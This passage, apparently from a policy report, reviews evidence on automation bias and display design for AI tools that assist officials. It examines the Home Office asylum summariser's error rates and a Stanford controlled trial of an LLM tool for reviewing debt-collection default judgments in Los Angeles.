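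This suggests that document tools will influence decisions more than risk scores have, improving some and worsening others. Few experiments have tested this prediction on real case files, though the controlled trial on default judgments in Los Angeles did.

Even a good measure of influence could fail to capture a filter's most important effect. In the city code example, reviewers could reject every false flag and show no automation bias in the records, yet still miss the 5 conflicts the tool didn't flag.

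### What makes people more or less likely to follow wrong advice

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that studies disagreed about automation bias even when the tools all suggested one answer for a person to accept or reject. Ziadeh and Knoche blame vague task descriptions, experiments without a realistic context and too little testing with the intended users. If they are right, there may be no general rate of automation bias, and it would help an office to ask which conditions apply to its work.

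The effort of checking is the best-supported explanation for why people accept a tool's advice. In the study by Beck and colleagues, participants caught most errors they could see by comparing two numbers but missed most of those that required applying a definition. They also rejected fewer statements when rejection meant more typing. HUD's deregulation tool created the same incentive on a larger scale by requiring several sentences from anyone who wanted to keep a regulation against its advice. Extra work also discourages people from changing correct output, so its effect on accuracy depends on how often the tool is right.

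Expertise helps people recognise an error only if they check for one. Ziadeh and Knoche report that experts in a field depend less on explanations of individual recommendations because they can often decide from the raw data. But the Greek teachers were experts, and so were the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Expertise is probably most useful for catching errors of interpretation, which untrained people may miss even when they read carefully.

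**A more accurate tool** can make reviewers less vigilant and still leave fewer mistakes. If a tool is right 98% of the time, reviewers will see one error in 50 files and may well stop looking for errors. Even if they catch only 10% of them, they will accept 18 wrong recommendations per 1,000. If a tool is right 90% of the time and reviewers catch 40% of its errors, they will accept 60. There is little evidence on how quickly people adjust to a tool's accuracy. Beck and colleagues made the first three statements either all right or all wrong, and this had no clear effect on how people treated the next seven, though three examples may be too few to change anyone's mind.

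Time pressure is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is less consistent. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, overloaded people either rely on the tool to save effort or stop using it because it adds to their work, and researchers don't yet know why they do one or the other. In the emissions experiment, people who took longer caught more errors but also rejected more correct statements. Participants chose their own pace, so more careful people may have worked more slowly. They spent about the same time on wrong statements as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), so a manager could not have used the timings to tell which errors they had noticed.

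**Higher stakes** should make people more careful, but experiments rarely create serious ones. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, and it made no difference, perhaps because the bonus was too small or people were already trying. Money also can't help someone who doesn't understand the definition. A judge who could send the wrong person to jail has a much stronger reason to check, which might partly explain why judges override scores so often. But judges and online workers differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show whether stakes are the reason.

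**Accountability** could help if officials expect someone to examine their reasoning. The Dutch civil servants' caution after the benefits scandal fits this idea, although the study did not test it. Public opinion may not supply the pressure, because a court could keep much of the public's confidence even if its judges barely looked at the files. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to assess sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's, but the gap disappeared overall when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally.

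## Choosing what the official sees, and when

Beck and colleagues' experiment on emissions figures suggests that people are more likely to accept a tool's mistake when checking it takes effort. When an office designs the screen, it does much to determine how hard checking will be. It can present the same finding as a shaded sentence, a warning or a proposed decision, either before or after the official has formed a view.

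### Six ways to show a result

Suppose a clerk is preparing a 40-page eviction file for a judge. The landlord had to give 30 days' notice before suing, and sued on 2 April. The claim form on page 4 dates the notice to 1 March, but the envelope on page 31 is postmarked 9 March, so the landlord sued six days too early. A tool that has processed the file could present its result in any of the following ways.

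| Display | What the clerk sees | Cheap to check | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight | The postmark, shaded on page 31 | The passage in its context | Why it matters; relevant passages without shading |
| Flag | "Possible defect in notice" | Whether this file has the defect, once the clerk finds the page | Defects in files without a flag |
| Recommendation | "Dismiss the claim" | Almost nothing | The facts behind it and the alternatives |
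| Explanation | "The landlord sued before the notice period ended" | Whether the conclusion follows from the stated facts | Whether those facts are true; how the tool really reached its answer |
| Quotation with page reference | "9 March", page 31 | Whether the words are there | Contrary passages elsewhere |
| Summary | Half a page on the dispute | Single statements, if they have page references | Everything it leaves out |

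Of these, highlighting makes the tool's mistakes easiest to recover from, because the whole document stays on the screen. If the tool highlights the wrong page, a clerk who keeps reading will still reach the envelope.

A summary is the hardest kind of output to check. If it repeats the date on the claim form and leaves out the envelope, every sentence in it still matches something in the file. The clerk can discover the omission only by reading the 40 pages. Page references would not help, because they would lead the clerk to page 4, where the date is 1 March.

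*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for records of witness testimony. Software breaks the testimony into separate facts, links each fact to the summary sentence that covers it, and lists any facts the summary omits. The clerk could then see "postmark of 9 March" among the missing items. But this only works if the software extracted the postmark as a fact, so an office still has to check the extracted facts against the full text.

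### Highlights and summaries

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) compared highlights and summaries in an experiment with 206 students from nine US law schools. Each student read three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and answered questions about the facts and the strength of the case. The researchers randomly gave students highlighting, a one-sentence summary, both or neither. The highlighting was blue shading, darker for words that had more influence on the model's summary.

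Students with only highlighting took just under 16 minutes on average, 30% less time than those without AI, who took just over 22. Students with only the summary took about as long as those without AI. Students with both seemed slower than those with only highlighting, but the evidence for that difference is weak. Average accuracy on the factual questions was between 85% and 88% in all four groups. The statistical test could rule out a difference of more than about seven percentage points between the best and worst groups, so a small loss of accuracy is still possible.

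The summaries had little chance of helping with these questions. One summary stated only that a defendant had used misleading information to try to collect a debt, but a question about that complaint asked for the state where the debt collector had an address for service. The students took part in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and a page-long summary from a current LLM would answer many more questions. The result is therefore evidence only against using very short summaries to find details.

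It is less clear why the highlighting helped. Students who had it did no better on questions whose answers were shaded, and their wrong answers followed the same pattern as other students'. A companion study found that they also divided their time between the parts of each document in the same proportions, which is some evidence that they did not skip the unshaded text. But the researchers used only complaints whose summaries two lawyers had both judged fit to publish, which was true of 58 out of 100. The results therefore don't show how students would cope with shading from a model that had misread the document.

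The kind of highlighting also matters. In an earlier test of the same model, two legal specialists checked its summaries against the complaints. Shading based on the model's internal weights cut their time from 148 to 83 seconds per document, while shading the words that also appeared in the summary saved no time. Thomson Reuters, which uses the model commercially, employed two of the four researchers in the 2024 study, under an agreement that guaranteed their academic freedom.

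Since then, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* has reported that a tool with highlights and citations improved both speed and accuracy in the Los Angeles trial. Midwest Frontier AI describes another recent experiment, in which about 100 Minnesota law students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro either from the start of a project or only for final editing. According to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, students with early access worked faster and better, and stayed ahead in later stages when neither group had AI. This is evidence against the fear that people who start with AI never understand the material. But the students used a general assistant, so the experiment can't show which form of output helped them.

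Staff may not prefer the display that works best, so an office that chooses by asking them could easily end up with a slower one. In interviews for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), some legal experts tried a tool that emphasises important words within a text. Four preferred AI-generated summaries, and one asked why they wouldn't simply use AI to produce a summary.

### Reasons and page references

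A written explanation can persuade a reviewer without making the answer easier to check. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI's answers on several kinds of tasks, including law school admission questions. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Explanations can also reduce over-reliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find the exit from a maze. An AI named an exit and, for some participants, also drew the route. In hard mazes, where following a drawn route was much easier than finding one, the drawing reduced over-reliance. In easy mazes it made little difference, presumably because people could check the answer without it.

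A page reference works much like the route drawn on the maze, though mazes are very different from case files. A clerk can check a postmark on page 31 in seconds, but a paragraph explaining why the notice was defective still leaves the clerk to search for the evidence. References should therefore help most with long documents and make little difference for a one-page letter.

Citations help only if somebody looks them up. Westlaw's tool cited four irrelevant provisions for its wrong answer about Alaska, and an official who looked up none of them might have trusted that answer more than one without citations. Software can do part of this checking by comparing every quotation with its source and rejecting any that do not match, which removes invented quotations before an official sees them.

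Checking that a quotation matches its source does not catch a misreading, such as the definitional errors that most people missed in the emissions experiment. It may help to put the relevant definition beside the quotation and to have the tool list the strongest passages for and against its answer. In the eviction file, the clerk would then see both dates.

### Before or after the official's own view

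Many public bodies show the tool's rating first and ask the official to confirm or change it. RisCanvi, which Catalonia uses to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend, works roughly this way, and officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) gives these figures and reports two experiments on whether showing the rating first affects decisions.

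The participants, all members of the public, read witness testimony about invented crimes and rated how likely each defendant was to be guilty. In each case, the testimony clearly pointed to guilt or innocence. Half the participants saw an AI rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other half gave their judgment before seeing the rating. The rating contradicted the testimony in one of three cases in the first experiment (150 people) and in three of nine in the second (260 people).

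| | AI rating first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | |
| Own judgment correct where the AI was wrong | 37% | 66% |
| Own judgment correct in both cases where the AI was right | 63% | 35% |
| Correct after confirming or changing the wrong rating | 34% | 43% |
| **Experiment 2** | | |
| Average guilt rating (0–100) where the AI wrongly suggested guilt | 28 | 18 |
| Average guilt rating where the AI wrongly suggested innocence | 71 | 80 |
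| Correct on all three wrong ratings after confirming or changing them | 30% | 31% |

The people in the right-hand column had not yet seen any AI rating when they gave their judgments. The gap between 37% and 66% therefore shows how much harm wrong advice does, but not that judging first protects the final decision. Once the same people saw the wrong rating, their accuracy fell to 43%, not significantly better than the 34% in the other group. In the second experiment, the two groups had almost the same final accuracy.

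Few people adopted the wrong rating outright. In the first experiment, only 10 of the 74 people who judged first ended up agreeing with it, but another 32 settled on "medium", even though the testimony was clear. An office that counted only how often its officials accept wrong advice would have missed most of the errors.

The participants were not officials, and the AI was wrong a third of the time, so the percentages will not apply to a ministry. But the experiments show that people can abandon a correct judgment they have already recorded, even in easy cases.

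Asking for a judgment first is an example of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they can rely on a quick answer. Agudo and colleagues also describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and others in which people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. When the AI was wrong, those who had answered first did better and followed it less often, but they still followed it sometimes.

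Cognitive forcing has several costs:

- People dislike it. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and that people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more.
- It can delay or weaken the help from good advice. In the first Agudo experiment, people who had not yet seen the AI's correct ratings did much worse on those cases, though the second experiment found no significant difference.
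- It takes time. If reading a file takes 20 minutes, forming an independent view of 1,000 files takes 333 hours, which may be the work the office wanted to save.
- It cannot prevent omission errors in a filtered search.

Having officials commit to a judgment before they see the AI's is more useful if a disagreement has consequences. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the official should decide, the AI should give a second opinion, and someone else should resolve any disagreement. With 85% accurate officials and a 90% accurate tool, as in the earlier example, a second official would have to read about 220 of every 1,000 files. That is a lot of extra work for parking appeals but may be reasonable for evictions or asylum claims. An office could also require a first judgment only for its most serious cases and a random sample of the rest.

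### The Home Office's asylum tools

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, decides asylum claims partly using interviews whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. It has introduced two LLM tools for this work. Asylum Case Summarisation turns a transcript into a short document for the official deciding the claim. Asylum Policy Search answers questions in a chat window by finding and summarising the ministry's notes on conditions in different countries. The ministry designed the search tool so officials still need to open the full note.

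The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives the results of the pilots, which compared officials who had a tool with officials who did not.

| | Interview summariser | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
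| Cases logged with and without it | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
| Would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

The 23 minutes were saved on reviewing transcripts, which implies that the task took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Of the 37 minutes saved on policy search, about 12 were saved before the interview and 25 while officials wrote the decision. Officials logged their own cases, and the ministry chose units that were available, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, savings this large are probably at least partly real.

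In the pilot, specialists read every interview summary before an official could use it. They removed the 9% that were inaccurate or lacked information, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The pilot's findings about decisions therefore apply only to summaries that a specialist had approved.

In the survey, 23% of the 26 respondents (about six people) were not fully confident in the summaries, and only 42% thought the summary contained the right amount of information. Some interviewees reported saving little time because the summary did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple, which removed the easiest way to check a summary. Users of the search tool reported that 82% of their queries returned enough information and references, and 5% of survey respondents lacked confidence in the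 tool's accuracy.

There is much less evidence on decisions. The ministry put a sample of decisions through its normal quality checks and found that similar shares passed with and without each tool, but it did not publish the sample's size. Nobody gave officials a faulty summary to see if they would notice, or had two officials decide the same claim, one with a summary and one without. The evaluators tested for over-reliance on the summaries by interviewing officials, none of whom thought the summary had influenced them. People are unreliable judges of what influenced them, as the pilots who "remembered" signals that had never appeared show. There were also too few cases to test properly whether outcomes differed between groups of claimants.

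The ministry gave all asylum decision-makers access to policy search from July 2025. In *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister then responsible, Norris, confirmed that the summariser had become operational on 27 April 2026. He added that it could not decide a claim and that officials had to read all the evidence specific to the claimant before deciding it.

The time saving is in tension with that requirement. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) points out that officials would otherwise have spent the 23 minutes reading transcripts, and concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That is a little too strong, since knowing the outline from a summary can help someone read the full transcript faster. But officials may also have skimmed, and the published evaluation doesn't distinguish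 faster reading from skimming.

#### Live results and objections

After the rollout, specialists checked only a sample of summaries. Of the 203 they examined between April and July 2026, 45 (22%) failed. They sent 56 that had failed or raised concerns to a second review, where 30 failed, or 15% of the original sample. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* contrasts both figures with the 9% in the pilot. The comparison is rough because the ministry may have used different standards. If the sample was random, the true first-stage failure rate was probably between 17% and 28%.

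According to Illingworth, a summary failed if specialists found it useless for getting an overview of the case or gave it a low score for factual consistency. The specialists also scored whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low score on this did not count as a failure. The published failure rate may therefore exclude the errors officials are least likely to notice.

Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that obtained many of these details, wants the ministry to suspend both tools. In *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the group objects that specialists checked just 0.3% of summaries, a share based on 203 checks and an estimated 70,000 cases. A sample of 203 is respectable for measuring the error rate, however many summaries there were, but checking so few barely protects claimants because nearly every faulty summary stays in use. Specialists had checked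 every summary in the pilot.

The group's other objections include:

- The ministry does not tell claimants about the tools, and they can't see or correct the summaries of their own interviews.
- The ministry has not published the summariser's instructions and has no plans for an independent audit.
- Nobody routinely checks the text that policy search generates. Norris had told Parliament in April that expert testing of this tool was continuing, but his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that it had stopped.
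- The monthly number of first decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than a year earlier, and the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer.

*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) adds that officials do not have to check the tools' output against the sources. A legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned concludes that the ministry's use of the tools is probably unlawful.

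The fall in decisions shows that saving 23 minutes on one task need not produce faster decisions overall. It doesn't show that the summariser slowed anyone down, since staffing, policy and the mix of claims could all have changed. Claimants' lack of access is the more serious objection, because the claimant knows best which facts matter and is most likely to notice that one is missing.

The ministry mainly replies that trained caseworkers make every decision and use the tools only to navigate interview records and policy information. It also cites its quality checks on decisions, a training programme and an inbox for reporting errors. According to Illingworth, that inbox received seven reports in four months, which probably reflects underreporting. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the information regulator, the ICO, upheld the ministry's refusal to release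 more about its pilot evaluation.

Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) summarises a WIRED report that in October 2026 the ministry repeated a commitment to publish updated evaluations. The UK's borders inspector had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for the following year's inspections. The inspector had already found that one of the tools varied in effectiveness and reliability.

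Open Rights Group says both tools use GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A current model would probably make fewer factual mistakes, but its summary would still have to leave out most of a 50-page interview, and officials would still need a way to find out what was missing.

### Matching the display to the task

When an official needs to find a fact, such as a date or an address, the evidence supports showing highlights or short quotations with page references beside the full document. The official can then confirm a result in seconds, and a summary adds little. A "not found" result is harder to check, so the tool should list which pages it processed and which it could not read.

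A long narrative is different, because its meaning can depend on how the parts fit together. In an asylum interview, a date on page 6 may seem to contradict one on page 38 until the claimant explains the difference on page 44. If the stakes are high, the official should read the account first and record a provisional view. The tool can then list events and apparent contradictions with page references, and a second official can look at any serious disagreement. This recommendation is a judgment from fairly indirect evidence, since no experiment described here tested that sequence with real asylum officials. The sequence would also save much less time than a summary. If the office can't do a full reading, it should at least put a page reference beside every statement in the summary and let the claimant correct it.

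When the tool orders a queue, the official mainly needs to know why a file is near the top. A note such as "Eviction on Friday, page 2" gives a reason that anyone can check, unlike a score such as "priority 87". The office should keep any predicted outcome off the screen, because seeing it could anchor the official's decision on the file as well as the file's place in the queue. None of these experiments tested queues. To catch urgent files that the tool has ranked too low, the office can set a maximum waiting time after which any file moves to the top, and have someone open a few randomly chosen files from the bottom each day.

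## A controlled trial on court default judgments in Los Angeles

Court staff in Los Angeles search long files for specific facts when they review requests for default judgment. Researchers at Stanford University have used real files from that court to test a tool that gives page references.

A default judgment is a ruling that the plaintiff wins because the defendant did not respond to the lawsuit. Stanford Impact Labs' *Fortifying Families through Digital Access to Justice*, a funder's page about the project, calls it "an automatic loss". Defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection cases in the Los Angeles court. In the rest, nobody argues for the defendant, so court staff are usually the last people who could notice a defective claim.

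Many of the plaintiffs are debt buyers, firms that buy unpaid debts from the original lenders and try to collect them. According to California Courts, the state's Fair Debt Buying Practices Act, in force since 2014, requires them to support certain facts with sworn documents before they can win by default. If a debt buyer has not complied, the court may not enter a default judgment and can dismiss the case (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). A judgment can let the plaintiff take money from the defendant's wages. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) describes a woman in Michigan who lost a quarter of her wages for more than eight weeks over an old utility bill she did not know she owed.

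In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) report that the court sends up to 30,000 debt collection requests a year to its staff lawyers, who spend about four minutes on each. The files in their sample averaged 55 pages, which would leave less than five seconds per page. At that pace, reviewing 30,000 requests takes about 2,000 hours, roughly one lawyer's working year. Stanford's Rhode Center, on its project page, describes the court as a national leader because its staff check these requests at all.

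### What the court had approved

The researchers audited 188 debt-buyer cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted default judgment. Law students read each file three times independently, taking about 14 minutes per reading, and the majority answer became the reference label. The students followed guidelines the researchers had written with the court's judges and lawyers.

By those labels, the court should have refused 4% of the judgments outright, for instance because the plaintiff had sued too late. It should have reduced the amount in 10% and required an amended complaint first in 32%. The 4% comes from about eight cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 8%. If that range held for all 30,000 requests, the court would be granting between 600 and 2,400 judgments a year that it should have refused.

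The researchers call the defects in the 32% minor because the plaintiff could probably fix them. But the statute bars a default judgment for any debt buyer who has not complied.

The court's staff seem to have approved nearly every request for default judgment. The researchers chose about half of their cases from such requests without regard to outcome. The court had granted every request in that half, including six with a defect that should have prevented judgment.

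### How the Default Assistant works

The researchers built a tool called the Default Assistant, which checks seven requirements:

- **Last payment date:** the complaint states when the defendant last paid, sworn evidence supports the date, and the plaintiff sued within four years of it.
- **Debtor address:** the complaint gives the defendant's last known address in the original lender's records, with sworn evidence.
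- **Balance at write-off:** the complaint states what the defendant owed when the lender wrote off the debt, with sworn evidence.
- **Chain of title:** the complaint names every later owner of the debt, with sworn evidence of each transfer.
- **Agreement to the debt:** the file contains a contract or a suitable monthly statement.
- **Sworn declaration:** somebody with personal knowledge of the records has signed a declaration under penalty of perjury.
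- **Consistency:** the request for judgment does not ask for more than the complaint did.

The tool divides each requirement into smaller questions, such as whether the complaint states a last payment date. It handles each question as follows:

1. Text recognition software converts the file, which may include scanned images, into text and keeps the layout of tables and headings.
2. The tool splits the text by page and retrieves the 4 or 10 pages closest in meaning to the question.
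3. An LLM (GPT-4.1, from OpenAI) extracts the quotations and tables that bear on the answer.
4. Ordinary software searches for each extract in the original file. If it finds a match, it replaces the model's version with the exact original text; if not, it discards the extract.
5. The LLM receives only the confirmed extracts, recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", and writes a short explanation with citations. The reviewer can click on a citation to see the passage highlighted on its page.

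If any of the smaller answers is "Not Satisfied", the tool flags the whole requirement.

The fourth step removes invented quotations, but it cannot correct for a page the second step failed to retrieve. If the missing page proves the last payment, the tool will probably raise a flag by mistake, which the reviewer can check. But suppose the complaint dates the last payment to 2022 and a bank statement on page 47 shows it was in 2018. If the tool doesn't retrieve page 47, it may recommend "Satisfied" and support that with a genuine quotation.

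The researchers also tested whether the tool treats defendants differently by race or sex. They ran each of 155 cases eight times, each time replacing the defendant's name throughout the file with one that Americans tend to associate with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white women or men. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between any two groups, and the statistical test ruled out a difference of more than two points. This is reassuring about names, although a name has little bearing on whether a balance matches a bank statement. The researchers did not vary addresses or spending patterns, which can also indicate race. They also did not test the reviewers, who might accept the same flag more readily for one defendant than for another, as some Dutch participants did with predictions about teachers.

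### The trial

Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students for a four-hour session. One of the court's lawyers helped design the 80 minutes of training, which included practice on real files. The researchers then randomly assigned the students to work with or without the tool, in separate rooms. Each student received 12 cases and had up to ten minutes for each. Both groups used a website that listed the same requirements and differed only in whether it showed the tool's recommendations and citations.

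The analysis compares 204 case reviews from each group, or 408 in total. Sixty-six students reviewing 12 cases each would have produced up to 792. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though the researchers may have left out reviews that had no counterpart in the other group.

Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The time per requirement fell from about 49 seconds to 37, or from nearly six minutes per case to just over four. They saved the most time, 30–34%, on the four requirements that involve searching several pages for a fact. On agreement to the debt, where the evidence is usually in one place, they saved only 7%, which could be due to chance. Students with the tool were not significantly more confident in their answers.

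#### Who benefited from the extra accuracy

In the check of the last payment date, for example, 32 of the 204 reviews involved a defective case. Students without the tool caught 29 of the 32, a recall of 91%, but they also rejected about 42 of the 172 valid cases, so their precision was 41%. Students with the tool caught 31 and wrongly rejected about 23, for a recall of 97% and a precision of 57%. They made 24 errors, compared with 45 without the tool, and 19 of the 21 fewer errors were wrongful rejections.

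The published precision, recall and accuracy figures imply similar counts for the other requirements.

| Requirement | Defective cases | Caught without tool | Caught with tool | Valid cases rejected without tool | Valid cases rejected with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| Consistency | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
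| Balance at write-off | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of title | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Agreement to the debt | 0 | – | – | 10 | 4 |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | – | – | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 | 145 | 77 |

Students with the tool made 76 fewer errors, and wrongful rejections accounted for 68 of that reduction. This mostly helps the debt buyers, who would otherwise have to correct and refile sound papers, and the court, which would have to review them again. Defendants benefit when reviewers catch defects, and the tool raised the share they caught from 75% to 84%. Of the 11 defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, students without the tool caught 8 and students with it caught 9.

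A gain in accuracy can hide a drop in recall. For debtor address, accuracy rose from 85% to 92%, one of the largest gains in the trial, while recall fell from 0.68 to 0.63. The drop amounts to a single case, so it isn't evidence that the tool made students miss defects, but there is also no sign that it helped them find more. Both groups missed about a third of the defective addresses.

The opposite happened with consistency, where students with the tool caught 17 of the 18 excessive requests instead of 11 but wrongly rejected five more valid ones, so accuracy barely moved (90% to 91%). The increase in excessive requests caught is probably the trial's most valuable result for defendants, because such requests can make them pay money that the plaintiff never claimed in the complaint. The result rests on few cases. The paper's text attributes the change to one or two cases, although its recall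 figures imply six reviews.

The Pew Charitable Trusts tell policymakers that the tool can reduce errors by 53% and time by 33%. Those figures come from an earlier version of the study, and each is the largest statistically significant reduction for any single requirement. Across all the requirements in that version, errors fell by roughly 40% and time by 26%.

### Students, tool and both together

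Each group made 1,428 decisions (204 reviews of seven requirements). The published figures also allow a comparison with the tool's own recommendations.

| | Errors | Accuracy | Defects caught, of 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 167 | 88.3% | 67 |
| Tool alone | 106 | 92.6% | not reported |
| Students with the tool | 91 | 93.6% | 75 |
| Approving everything unread | 89 | 93.8% | 0 |

Students with the tool did slightly better than the tool alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The tool alone was 93% accurate on consistency, compared with 91% for students using it, so the students' changes to its recommendations introduced more errors than they corrected.

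The last row shows why accuracy is a poor measure for this task. Only 6% of the decisions involved a defect, so a reviewer who approved every request without opening the file would have been right 94% of the time. That reviewer's recall, the share of defects caught, would have been zero. The paper doesn't report the tool's own recall.

Worledge and colleagues measured over-reliance by counting the cases where a student followed a wrong recommendation from the tool and a student without the tool got the answer right. They found only a few such cases for each requirement, and students with the tool caught most of its mistakes. Appropriate reliance was more common. Students usually accepted correct recommendations, including many in cases that students without the tool got wrong, and these gains outweighed the losses from over-reliance. The method compares different people on the same case,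 so it cannot show what any one student would have decided without the tool.

If the students caught more than half of the tool's 106 mistakes, they accepted at most 52, so at least 39 of their 91 errors came from rejecting correct recommendations. An office that trained its staff only to distrust the tool could easily increase errors of this kind.

### How well the result might transfer to the court

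The trial used students who had never reviewed a debt collection case, while the court's lawyers may have handled hundreds. Without the tool, experienced staff would probably make fewer mistakes than the students, leaving it less to improve. Most of the accuracy gain in the trial came from reducing wrongful rejections, which may rarely occur in the court because its staff reject very few requests. But the staff also let through far more defects than the students did, so they have more left to catch. How many more they would catch with the tool depends on why they approve defective requests now. A tool can help if they lack the time to find the defects, but not if they see them and consider them unimportant.

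The court's lawyers also have about four minutes per case instead of ten. With less time, unaided reviewers would find fewer defects, which could make the tool look better. Aided reviewers would have less time to open the citations, which could increase over-reliance. The time saving might also shrink, because both groups would tend to use all the time they had. Students with the tool needed only slightly more than four minutes on average, which is mildly encouraging.

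Both groups worked from a checklist, which the court's standard procedure does not include. This made the comparison fair, but it probably also made the unaided students better than the court's current reviewers, so the trial probably understated what a court would gain by adopting both the tool and the checklist. Part of that gain would not require AI, since students with a checklist, training and up to ten minutes per case caught three quarters of the defects unaided. Spending ten minutes on each of 30,000 requests would take 5,000 hours a year, or one and a half more lawyers than the court's four-minute reviews require. The trial did not compare the tool with that option.

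The website marked any requirement a student had not finished as satisfied, which was the right answer 94% of the time. If students without the tool ran out of time more often, this rule would have raised their accuracy and made the tool's advantage in accuracy look smaller than it was. It would also have lowered their recall and made the tool's advantage in recall look larger, because every defect they did not reach counted as a miss. The paper doesn't report how many answers were filled in this way.

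**The small number of defects** is the trial's most serious weakness. No case lacked a valid sworn declaration or evidence of agreement, so the trial cannot show whether the tool helps reviewers notice when one is missing. Removing a few cases also reversed one of the recall results. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the study, reported that recall for the balance at write-off fell from 0.82 to 0.76 with the tool. After the researchers removed 12 of the 180 test cases, mostly because they lacked three independent readings, recall rose from 0.79 to 0.86 with the tool. The gain in average accuracy hardly changed (4.9 points, then 5.3), so it is much more dependable than any single recall figure.

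The reference labels are also uncertain. Two readers disagreed about the last payment date in 12% of cases (a kappa of 0.60), which is as high as the error rate of students with the tool. Taking the majority of three readings makes the labels more reliable, but some of the remaining "errors" may be mistakes in the labels. The labels and the tool were both based on the same smaller questions about each requirement, which may have helped the tool match the labels. The people who built the tool also ran the trial, so an independent replication would be useful.

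The trial took place in one evening-length session, so it does not show whether, over several months, staff would be more likely to stop opening citations that nearly always prove correct or to learn which of the tool's answers to doubt. The California judge Karin Schwartz (2026), in *Can AI reduce the work it creates?*, adds that a court-wide tool can repeat a mistake far more consistently than a single judge would. A misreading that affects 1% of files would recur about 300 times a year in Los Angeles, always with the same plausible explanation. She still considers default review a good task for AI, because much of it is checking whether a document is present and whether two amounts match.

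Changes in the law or court policy could also cause problems, because someone would have to revise the tool's instructions to match. Several of the court's judges, for example, are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules. The researchers built each requirement as a separate module to make such revisions easier, but they acknowledge that software can still make a court slower to change its practice.

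### Trials in working courts

No results from the tool's use in the Los Angeles court have appeared. The researchers are planning a year-long study there, and Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) reported in August that the project had new funding to pilot and evaluate the tool there. The researchers think a similar tool could help with eviction cases, where staff have to compare leases with rent records, but nobody has yet tested the tool on those files. About a third of the county's eviction cases ended in default judgment in 2023, and 14% of tenants had a lawyer, compared with 92% of landlords.

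The closest thing to a later court trial is the Pakistani experiment with JudgeGPT, which also measured how many cases courts resolved. Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who had received the assistant and specific training in March 2024. In the median district, where the share was about 20%, courts resolved 1,848 more cases that year than they would have with no such judges, an increase of 6.3%. If only the trained judges worked faster, each would have had to resolve about 30% more cases. That seems like a lot for a tool they opened little more than once a week, so other differences between districts may explain part of the increase.

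Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell very slightly, which Mehmood and colleagues treat as a sign that quality did not suffer. They could not yet see how often higher courts reversed the decisions. Appeals would be an even weaker measure of quality in Los Angeles, because a defendant who never responded to the lawsuit is unlikely to appeal the judgment. To find out whether the tool protects these defendants, the court will need someone to reread a random sample of approved requests.

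## Checking whether the review was real

If the Los Angeles court rereads a sample of approved requests, it will learn whether the decisions were right, but not whether an official examined each file or accepted the tool's answer without checking. This matters because officials who accept every answer won't catch the tool's future mistakes.

### What an office can record

An office can usually record with little effort how long the reviewer spent on each file, whether they opened the source document, whether they overruled the tool, and what reason they gave.

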